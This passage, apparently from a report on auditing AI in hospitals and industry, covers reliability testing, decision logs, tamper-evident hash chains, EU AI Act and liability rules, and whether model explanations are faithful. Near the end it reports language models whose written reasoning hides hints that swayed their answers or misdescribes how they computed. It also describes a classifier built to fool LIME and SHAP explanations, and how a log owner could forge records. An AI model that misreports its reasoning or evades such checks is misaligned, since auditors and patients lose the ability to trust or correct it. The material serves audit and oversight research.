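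Both papers also considered ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. But the faults that cause failures most often appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing made the mean time to failure only 3.6 times as long.

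Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions and let them vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². But testing can't establish that the failures are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers would assume independence and claim a joint failure rate around 1,000 times too low. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

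Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that handles one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing at a tenth of a second per test, instead of more than a million years. A dosing tool seems to fit this description, since a computer can run thousands of prescriptions through it in an hour, but establishing the right dose for each prescription takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and said the doubt was now about whether the test setup and its answer key could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

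Most vial-inspection and dosing tools don't need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. But even 30,000 independent, correctly labelled cases from real use are hard for a hospital to collect, and a new model version can invalidate the test results.

### Evidence from outside the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this partial knowledge without making up what they don't know. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cover systems that sometimes fail.

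Suppose she wants to show that a vial inspector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cracked vials (*p*), and the design evidence already makes her 90 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 in a million (*ε*). Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method picks the least favourable one. Before any failures, this puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly *ε* and the other 10 per cent just above *p*. After *n* successes, the odds that the inspector is good enough are about 9 × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*). For 95 per cent confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so

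*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *ε*) ≈ 7,500.

That is a quarter of the 30,000 cases in the table. If she had started only 10 per cent confident, she would have needed about 52,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers required 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method, 69 million with the strong prior and 476 million with the weak one. After one death, however, the strong prior required more miles than a standard Bayesian analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start (3.9 billion compared with 1.15 billion, for a somewhat stricter target).

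One possible basis for the 90 per cent is a good record with the same development method. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that the next product succeeds, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent. But someone would have to know that all eight earlier products met the one-in-a-million target, which is very hard to find out. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to justify a strong enough prior for the most demanding targets.

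Their better suggestion is to base the reliability claim on a system simpler than the AI. In the water network, a single system that provided the whole 5,000-fold reduction in risk would need about 15,000 failure-free test demands. The automatic trip is allowed to fail once in 500 demands because the operator provides the rest of the reduction, so it needs only about 1,500, which engineers can run on a rig. The smaller number is enough only if the trip and the operator don't fail together. Engineers also need to reassess the trip whenever the AI changes, because a new version may cause emergencies that the old one never did.

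Salako and Muhammad describe a related design in which one channel proposes an action and a second checks it, and the system switches to a minimal-risk fallback if the check fails. A dosing tool could work this way with a fixed dosing table as its fallback.

Limiting the cases a system handles also helps. A hospital with only 30 dialysis cases in its test data can send all dialysis patients to a pharmacist. The reliability claim then covers fewer patients, but the evidence supports it, provided that the software reliably recognises who is on dialysis.

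### Putting the argument in writing

An assurance case states a claim about a system and gives the argument and evidence for it. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a widely used method for building assurance cases for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence during the model's development. The process has six stages, from defining the model's role in the wider system to checking the model after integration, and produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the process for a model that detects pedestrians for emergency braking.

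In a much smaller case for the vial inspector, the claim might be that version 3.2 misses fewer than 1 in 100 cracked vials on line 4. The argument would be that the test result supports this claim if the four other statements in the table are also true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed the test | 299 cracked vials, one image each, none missed | Repeat images of the same vial |
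| The cracks resemble real ones | Comparison with a year of cracked vials from line 4 | Laboratory cracks that all run the same way |
| The labels are right | Microscope check by staff who had not seen the output | Cracks too fine for the microscope |
| The test was new to the model | Vials made after training ended; one version tested | Earlier versions tried on the same vials |
| The line has not changed | Daily camera check with reference vials | A new glass supplier |

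Laying the case out like this helps an auditor see what to challenge. A well-known weakness is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, in part because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite this confirmation bias and that analysts should try to show a system is unsafe.

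One response is a newer approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires each claim to be accompanied by its "defeaters", the reasons it might be wrong, as in the last column. If the supplier's own team lists them and is complacent, it is likely to miss some, so the deployer should give the job to someone who gains nothing from approval.

Standards give limited guidance on what such a case should contain for AI. ISO and the IEC are following their 2024 technical report with a specification, TS 22440, that sets requirements. Its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing either. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to the draft scope from BSI, the specification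 supplies the extra requirements that the new edition of IEC 61508 attaches to its second class of AI software. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a system's reliability.

### Sampling decisions in live use

Once a system is running, auditors can check its actual decisions, and the same arithmetic applies. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains any error is

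1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If an AI system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, about three in five audits of 500 randomly sampled decisions will find no errors. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A sample of 500 with no errors rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 0.6 per cent, so a hospital with 100,000 AI recommendations a year could still have nearly 600 wrong ones. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise 70 per cent, the chance that an audit of 500 decisions finds an error, at the same rate of one in 1,000, falls from 39 to 30 per cent.

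In risk-weighted sampling, an auditor checks more of the decisions where errors are more likely or would do more harm. Suppose the hospital's 100,000 recommendations include 100 errors, and 80 of these are among 5,000 recommendations for children and for patients with failing kidneys. An auditor who takes 400 of her 500 cases from that group and 100 from the rest has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding an error. If she has guessed wrong and all 100 errors lie outside the group, her chance drops to 10 per cent, well below what a plain random sample of 500 would give her.

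The raw result does not directly measure the overall error rate. She would expect six or seven errors in her 500 cases, or about 1.3 per cent, when the true rate is 0.1 per cent. She can correct for this if she knows each decision's chance of selection. An error from the high-risk group stands for 12.5 errors, because she checked 8 per cent of that group. A single error among the other 100 cases would add 950 to her estimate of the hospital's errors, so the corrected figure can be very unstable. She cannot make the correction if she picked cases by hand or gave some decisions no chance of selection.

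The most dangerous way to choose which decisions to audit is to rely on the model's own risk ratings. At the packaging site, the tool had rated every deviation low or medium, so auditors who concentrated on high-rated deviations would have read no reports from that site. Even a small random sample from each site would have given reviewers some of the wrong ratings to check.

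## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision, and who can obtain it?

An auditor can examine only what was recorded about a decision, whether she picked it at random or because a patient died. Suppose a hospital's dosing tool, built on a large language model, reads a patient's chart, looks up a guideline and recommends 180 milligrams of an antibiotic. A doctor accepts the recommendation, the patient's kidneys fail, and an investigator opens the case four months later. The investigator needs the following fields in the decision record.

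| Field | What to store | What she can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact values the tool received, with units | Whether the tool erred or had the wrong weight for the patient |
| Version | The model and the software around it | Which other patients got advice from the same version |
| Settings and prompt | Thresholds, randomness settings, standing instructions | Whether the model failed or someone configured it badly |
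| Retrieved documents | The text itself, not a link to it | Whether the guideline contained the wrong dose |
| Tool calls | Each request and each reply | Whether a calculator returned 180 or the model miscopied it |
| Output | The full text, before and after other software edited it | What the tool recommended |
| Confidence | The score, if the system produces one | Whether the case should have gone to a pharmacist |
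| What the operator saw | The screen, including any warnings | Whether the doctor could have noticed the error |
| What the operator did | Accepted, changed or rejected, and any reason given | Who chose the final dose |
| Time | When each step happened, by synchronised clocks | Whether the latest blood test had arrived |
| Identity | The patient, the operator and the system that acted | Whose dose it was and who approved it |

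The record must include the input the tool received, because hospitals later correct their charts. If a laboratory reported normal kidney function at noon and corrected the result to kidney failure at two o'clock, a recommendation made at one o'clock would look wrong against the corrected chart. The record must also include what the doctor saw on the screen. If the hospital's software displayed only the first two lines of the output and cut off a warning, a record of the output alone would make the doctor look careless.

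According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds used to produce a particular result.

Some of the evidence concerns people's decisions about the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals, waivers and the reasons for them in the same log as technical events. Each approval would name its owner and its scope, such as one hospital department. At the packaging site whose deviations the AI tool underrated, such records would have shown at once whether anyone had approved the tool for use there.

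### Detecting changes to the log

The people who keep a record may have reasons to change it. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short string called a digest, and with a good function nobody can in practice find different data that gives the same digest. In a chain, each digest depends on the current record and on the digest before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

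Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a simpler one shows the mechanism. It multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the dose in the new record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 1 and the first record has a dose of 180 milligrams, so the first digest is 31 + 180 = 211. Suppose that after the patient's injury, someone at the company that supplied the tool changes the first record to 80 milligrams, so that the doctor seems to have more than doubled the dose.

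| Record | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool recommends 180 mg (changed to 80 mg) | 211 | 111 |
| 2. Doctor orders 180 mg | 739 | 630 |
| 3. Nurse gives 180 mg | 158 | 767 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 111 for the first record but finds 211 in the log, and so knows that something has changed. If the forger also replaces the 211, the second digest no longer matches, and each further replacement creates a mismatch in the next digest until the end of the chain.

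But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate the digests. The chain 111, 630, 767 is as consistent as the original, and only someone who kept the old final digest, 158, somewhere else can expose the forgery. The hospital or an independent timestamping service could hold that copy. If the supplier sends a digest every midnight, it can still rewrite a record from nine in the morning undetected for the next 15 hours. The digest also cannot restore the original record, so somebody has to keep a full copy as well.

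Deleting the end of a log is even easier. If the third record is removed, the remaining chain, 211, 739, still passes every check. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but with a simple chain this reveals a deletion only if a later entry survives. Detecting a missing end again requires a digest or a count of entries from outside the log.

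A hash chain also does not ensure that its contents are true or complete. If a nurse gave 200 milligrams but typed 180, the false record still passes verification. If a pharmacist telephoned a warning and nobody logged the call, checking the chain will not reveal the omission.

Ojewale and colleagues build their design around such a chain. Small programs inside the training and operating software send events to the log, people add their approvals through a separate tool, and auditors can check the chain, filter it by model or date, and export part of it. To show that this is feasible, the researchers wrote a small open-source library. They say that adding it to existing software takes modest effort, but they report no measurements of speed or storage and no trial with auditors. Their two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a clinic's note-writing assistant, are invented, and they argue that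 the log would have helped in both. They call for field experiments.

For each request in live use, the library stores digests of the question and the answer, with an optional short preview. A digest can confirm that a copy of the answer is genuine, but nobody can use it to recover what the answer said, such as a dose, so the full text has to be stored somewhere else.

### Running the decision again

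Replaying a vial-inspection model's decision is fairly simple if the manufacturer kept the image and the model version. An LLM's decision is harder to replay.

One reason a replay can differ from the original is that an LLM chooses its words partly at random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing it from several candidates with different probabilities. Suppose the dosing tool gave "80" a probability of 97 per cent and "180" a probability of 3 per cent, and happened to pick "180". A single replay will almost certainly produce the harmless dose. Engineers can remove this variation by recording the seed of the random number generator and reusing it in the replay, or by making the model always choose the most likely token (temperature zero).

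Rounding causes variation even at temperature zero. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The processors that run LLMs add up long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. The advice about one patient can therefore depend on how busy the service was.

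Engineers can now largely solve the rounding problem on servers they control. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the core calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test workload that had taken 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces this slowdown by generating text the fast way, rechecking it with a fixed order of addition, and redoing only the parts that differ.

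The remaining obstacle is that the model may no longer be available. A hospital that rents a hosted LLM does not control the version, the software or the hardware, and Piernot points out that providers update and replace hosted models. If the provider retired the March version in June, no numerical method can then reproduce a decision that version made in March.

If the version still exists, replaying the case can be informative even if the replay is inexact. An investigator could run the case 300 times. If the tool recommends 180 milligrams nine times, it had roughly a 3 per cent chance of recommending that dose for this patient, which is a serious finding. If it never does, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident, by the same arithmetic as for the test cases, that the chance under these conditions is below 1 per cent. That would justify checking whether the log lists the wrong version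 or somebody has altered it, although the original output may just have been rare. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive check, which compares the recorded tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same random seed, allowing for rounding noise. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

With a good record, the investigator can do much of the audit without replaying the decision. She can compare the recommendation with the guideline the tool retrieved, redo any calculation, and check whether the confidence score should have sent the case to a pharmacist. She can also see that the doctor accepted the dose four seconds after it appeared. Without a replay, however, she cannot independently check that this model produced this output, or find out what it would have recommended if the kidney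 result had been right.

### Agents that cross several organisations

Suppose the hospital replaces the dosing tool with an agent. The agent reads the chart, queries a drug-database company, uses an outside provider's LLM to compare the options, and sends an order to a pharmacy, whose own agent substitutes a different strength. The hospital, the database company, the LLM provider and the pharmacy each hold part of the record. If each has a complete record of its part for 95 per cent of orders, and the gaps are independent, all four parts will exist for only about 81 per cent.

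Every organisation must attach the same identifier to its entries for an order so that the parts of the record can be joined. The record must also show on whose authority each agent acted, since the pharmacy's agent may have made its substitution under a standing rule that the hospital agreed to years ago. The agents must not be able to edit the log, or an agent with permission to change files on a server could damage the evidence of its own mistake.

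Because companies may refuse to share their full logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest exchanging signed pointers instead. The database company would give the hospital a signed reference to an entry in the company's log, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a digest of the data. If the company later gives its reply to an investigator, she can check that it matches the digest. This works only if the company still has the entry and agrees to produce it. The researchers' library writes to a single log file, so the exchange between organisations remains a proposal.

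To replay an agent's decision, the investigator has to feed the agent the recorded replies from each outside service, because the drug database may have changed since the original run and a live rerun could order the medicine again.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for systems that it classes as high-risk, but later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

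Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The main duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A dosing tool would usually belong to this group. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

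A control-room adviser may count as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Parliament and Council explain that systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation have no such function. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, a supplier could market its pumping adviser as a way to save electricity. The definition also mentions components whose failure endangers people or property, so it might still cover an adviser that could burst a water main.

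The Act divides the evidence between several duties:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must describe the system's design, data, testing, versions and later changes, and keep this material for national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market.
- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically. The events must help people to identify risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
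- **Retention.** Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence and authority.

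The logging duty is much vaguer than the table of fields above. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the matching input and the identity of the people who verified the result. For a dosing tool or a grid adviser, there is no explicit requirement to store the prompt, the retrieved documents or what the operator did. A log could show that a system was running normally on Tuesday and still not allow anyone to reconstruct Tuesday's decision. (Drug manufacturers have older and stricter record rules, and plant operators have guidance of their own.)

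Six months can also be too short. The recalled epinephrine had been on sale for about a year when its manufacturer withdrew it, and a transformer that an AI system wrongly judged healthy may take longer than that to fail. But six months is a minimum, and a deployer that deletes dosing logs as soon as it has passed would have trouble arguing that that period suits a tool whose harm may appear later.

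Finally, the Act gives some people a right to an explanation. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

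This right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and it expressly excludes critical infrastructure. Someone whose health insurer used AI to set her premium can use it, as can an emergency patient whom an AI triage system gave low priority. A household that loses power because an engineer followed an AI system's advice can't use it, and neither can the patient with the antibiotic overdose if the dosing tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

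It is unclear whether people can already use the right. The postponement does not mention this article, so, read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

### Evidence for an injured person

An injured patient may obtain more evidence by suing. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. Courts can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an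 easily understandable form, so handing over raw logs may not be enough.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise, so withholding a damaging log is risky. The rule is less helpful when the log no longer exists. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and her claim normally expires after 10 years. If the provider routinely deleted its logs after six months, it could argue that they were no longer at its disposal and that it had withheld nothing. The patient would then have to rely on a separate presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant can show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

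A record of the system's version may be needed to determine which law applies. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the new rules' starting date may bring an older product under them. A hospital that can't determine which version it was running may therefore be unable to tell a patient what rights she has.

The rules will also vary by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by about August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Some countries are creating new disclosure rules for these cases, while others rely on their existing procedures. The wording proposed in Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases.

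Only individuals, not companies, can use the directive to obtain a supplier's evidence. A water utility whose pump burst must therefore rely on its contract or on other national law.

### When the evidence is in the wrong place

Under the AI Act, the deployer must explain the decision, but the provider often holds the evidence. The hospital can tell the patient who was given low priority that the triage system scored her as low risk and that a nurse confirmed the score. To explain why the score was low, the hospital may need to know how the model handles chest pain in women of her age, and that information is in the provider's test results and training data. Piernot describes this as a common problem, with the evidence scattered among the software supplier, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model.

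The Act closes only part of this gap. Providers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. The full technical documentation goes to the authorities, who can also demand the provider's logs, but the Act gives deployers no general right to either.

A hospital that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for emergency triage could be in a worse position. It legally becomes the provider because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original provider must then normally hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital could have all the duties of a provider but little of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision.

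In a product liability case, the patient usually sues the manufacturer, but the hospital holds the record of what the doctor saw and did. The directive's disclosure duty covers only the parties to the case, so if the hospital isn't one of them, the patient needs another legal route to its records.

Deployers can avoid much of this trouble by negotiating contract terms before they buy. A hospital's contract could require the provider to put a version number on every output, give notice before updates, keep old versions for an agreed time, and run replays when the hospital investigates an injury. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a good reason to buy jointly or to make the terms compulsory.

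### Secrets, privacy and storage

Providers often cite trade secrets when they refuse access. This concern is reasonable for a model's parameters and training data, but it is a weak reason for withholding the patient's input, the output or a version number, which reveal little about how the provider built the model. Even a replay does not require the provider to hand over the parameters, because it can run the model itself while an independent expert watches. European courts can impose confidentiality on evidence disclosed under the directive, and authorities that obtain documents under the AI Act must protect trade secrets.

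Privacy is a more serious objection, because a complete decision record contains much of a patient's medical history. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and version numbers. But an investigator cannot judge a dose from metadata alone. It is better to keep the full text under the same protection as the medical chart and put only its digest in the chain. The hospital can then delete the text when the law requires it, and the chain stays intact. The digest also needs protection, because anyone can calculate the digests of all one million six-digit patient numbers and look for a match. The hospital should therefore mix a secret random value into each record before hashing it.

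Decision logs also record how staff behave. A log showing that a doctor accepted 40 recommendations in four seconds each can help show whether human review works. If managers use it to discipline people, doctors may learn to wait 30 seconds before clicking, which would make the evidence worthless. Ojewale and colleagues want access to the logs to be limited and itself logged.

Text is cheap to store. If each of 100,000 dosing recommendations a year takes up 100 kilobytes, including its documents and prompts, the total is 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Images take far more space. A run of 100,000 vials, with five two-megabyte photographs of each vial, produces a terabyte. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping the images for three years costs $720 per run.

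To save money, a manufacturer with hundreds of runs a year might keep images of all the rejected vials and a random 1 per cent of the accepted ones. That is enough to estimate error rates, but if a patient finds a cracked vial, there is a 99 per cent chance that its images were not kept. Even a complete archive may not help her, because unless each vial carries its own code, nobody can tell which of the 100,000 sets of photographs shows hers.

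## Is a model's own explanation evidence of how it decided?

A decision record can show that a model estimated a patient's risk of sepsis at 60 per cent without showing why. Many products therefore display an explanation beside the output. Some explanations are numbers that attribute part of the output to each input. Others are text that a large language model generates to explain its answer. Both kinds are themselves software outputs, and they can be wrong even when the answer is right.

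### Dividing a risk among the inputs

Suppose a sepsis model uses only two inputs, the patient's age and blood level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The model estimates the risk as 0.1 when neither is high, 0.3 when only lactate is high, 0.2 when only age is high, and 0.6 when both are high. The estimate for a patient with both is therefore 0.5 higher than for a patient with neither. Lactate accounts for 0.2 of that increase if it is added first, but 0.4 if it is added after age.

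| Order | Added by lactate | Added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Age, then lactate | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. They always add up to the total, here 0.5. Lundberg and Lee applied them to models under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to try, so software usually estimates the values from a random sample of orders, as *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) explains, and two runs may give slightly different numbers.

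With normal lactate, the model would have given this patient a risk of 0.2, a drop of 0.4, so lactate's 0.3 is not the amount by which the risk would have fallen. The model's rule can't be inferred from the explanation either. A second model that adds 0.3 for high lactate and 0.2 for high age would produce the same explanation for this patient, but it would give a young patient with high lactate a risk of 0.4, where the first model would give 0.3.

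The attributions also depend on the baseline, which here is a young patient with normal lactate. On a geriatric ward, a developer might reasonably choose an old patient with normal lactate, whose risk is 0.2. Lactate then receives all of the remaining 0.4 and age receives nothing, although the patient, the model and the output are the same. An auditor can't interpret an attribution without knowing its baseline.

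Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose the software receives two lactate readings that always agree, and the model uses only the first. SHAP's general-purpose approximation assumes that inputs are independent, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). This approximation would correctly give the second reading no credit, but only by running the model on impossible patients with one high and one normal reading. Another version of SHAP estimates a missing reading from the other. This avoids impossible patients but splits the credit equally between the readings, so the clinician sees credit given to an input that the model ignores.

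These numbers can't be used to check whether 0.6 is the right risk. If the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples, the explanation would still assign 0.3 to lactate and the numbers would still add up.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes LIME, another common method, which approximates the model around a single case. LIME alters the input many times, collects the model's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. For images, heat maps colour the areas that most influenced the output. If the neck of a vial is red on the map, the reviewer learns where to look, but not whether the model responded to a crack or to a reflection. The draft Annex 22 nevertheless calls for drug makers to use methods of this kind.

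### Do attributions follow the model?

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced an image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map of what the model had learned should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM still produced almost the same maps, because they mostly traced the edges in the photograph. A map like that would highlight a crack in a vial whether or not the model had detected it.

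Two years later, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a provider could manipulate the explanations LIME and SHAP produce. Using data that included the COMPAS defendants, they built a classifier that judged real people by race alone. Both methods test a model on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers added a component that recognised such cases and applied a harmless rule to them. The explanations then tended to point to the feature used in that rule instead of race. Few suppliers would go this far, but an attribution is weak evidence when it comes from a company that needs to pass the audit.

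### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps can improve the answer, and they look like a record of how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning faithful only if each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, no critical factor is missing, and the steps are sound.

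Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model's explanation did not match how it reached its answer. Researchers examining the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". Its answer was correct, but when asked how it had got there, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chain-of-thought, and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the written steps as an account of how the model worked.

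Researchers can test a stated reason by deleting it from the question and asking again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3 per cent of the time. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on three commercial models from 2025, blacking out the passage that each reasoning step quoted. About 10 per cent of the deletions changed the answer.

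These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are, because a model may give the same answer without a concept that was one of its real reasons. If a patient has a fever, a stiff neck and bacteria in her spinal fluid, a doctor who isn't told about the fever will still diagnose meningitis, even though the fever is a real reason for the diagnosis when the doctor knows about it. Redundant evidence may also help explain why, in the study by Bolla and colleagues, deletions changed 39.8 per cent of wrong answers but only 21.2 per cent of correct ones, since easy cases tend to contain several clues that are each sufficient. Chance variation could instead make the explanations look better than they are. One of the six models gave its usual answer in only 73 per cent of repeated runs with nothing deleted, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the missing concept.

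In the same study, researchers asked the same model a question ten times. The average overlap between the concepts listed in any two runs was at most 14 per cent, although most models usually repeated their answer. Differences in wording may explain some of the mismatch. Still, an investigator who replays a dosing decision could get the same dose with a different set of reasons, and would have no grounds for calling either set the real one.

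### Planting a hint

To find out whether reasoning omits something decisive, researchers add a factor that they know affects the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 models with downloadable parameters. Each model first answered a question normally. It then answered the same question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential, and a second AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The faithfulness rate is

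(influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

Early tests found that models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave older models sample questions with the correct answer always in the same position. This cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

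Young found higher rates of acknowledgement, at 69.7 per cent overall and between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent for individual models. Model size explained little of the difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal. In their reasoning, models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before in 35.5 per cent. This is a problem for a dosing tool, because a patient's chart is full of colleagues' opinions and earlier doses, which resemble the last two kinds of hint.

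Such rates depend partly on how they are measured. Young obtained 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. Scoring the same answers with a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. If a supplier advertises a faithfulness rate, an auditor needs to see the hints and the scoring rules.

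In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For one model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A hospital that stores only the final answers would lose most of these signs, and providers of many of the newest commercial models release only a summary of the working.

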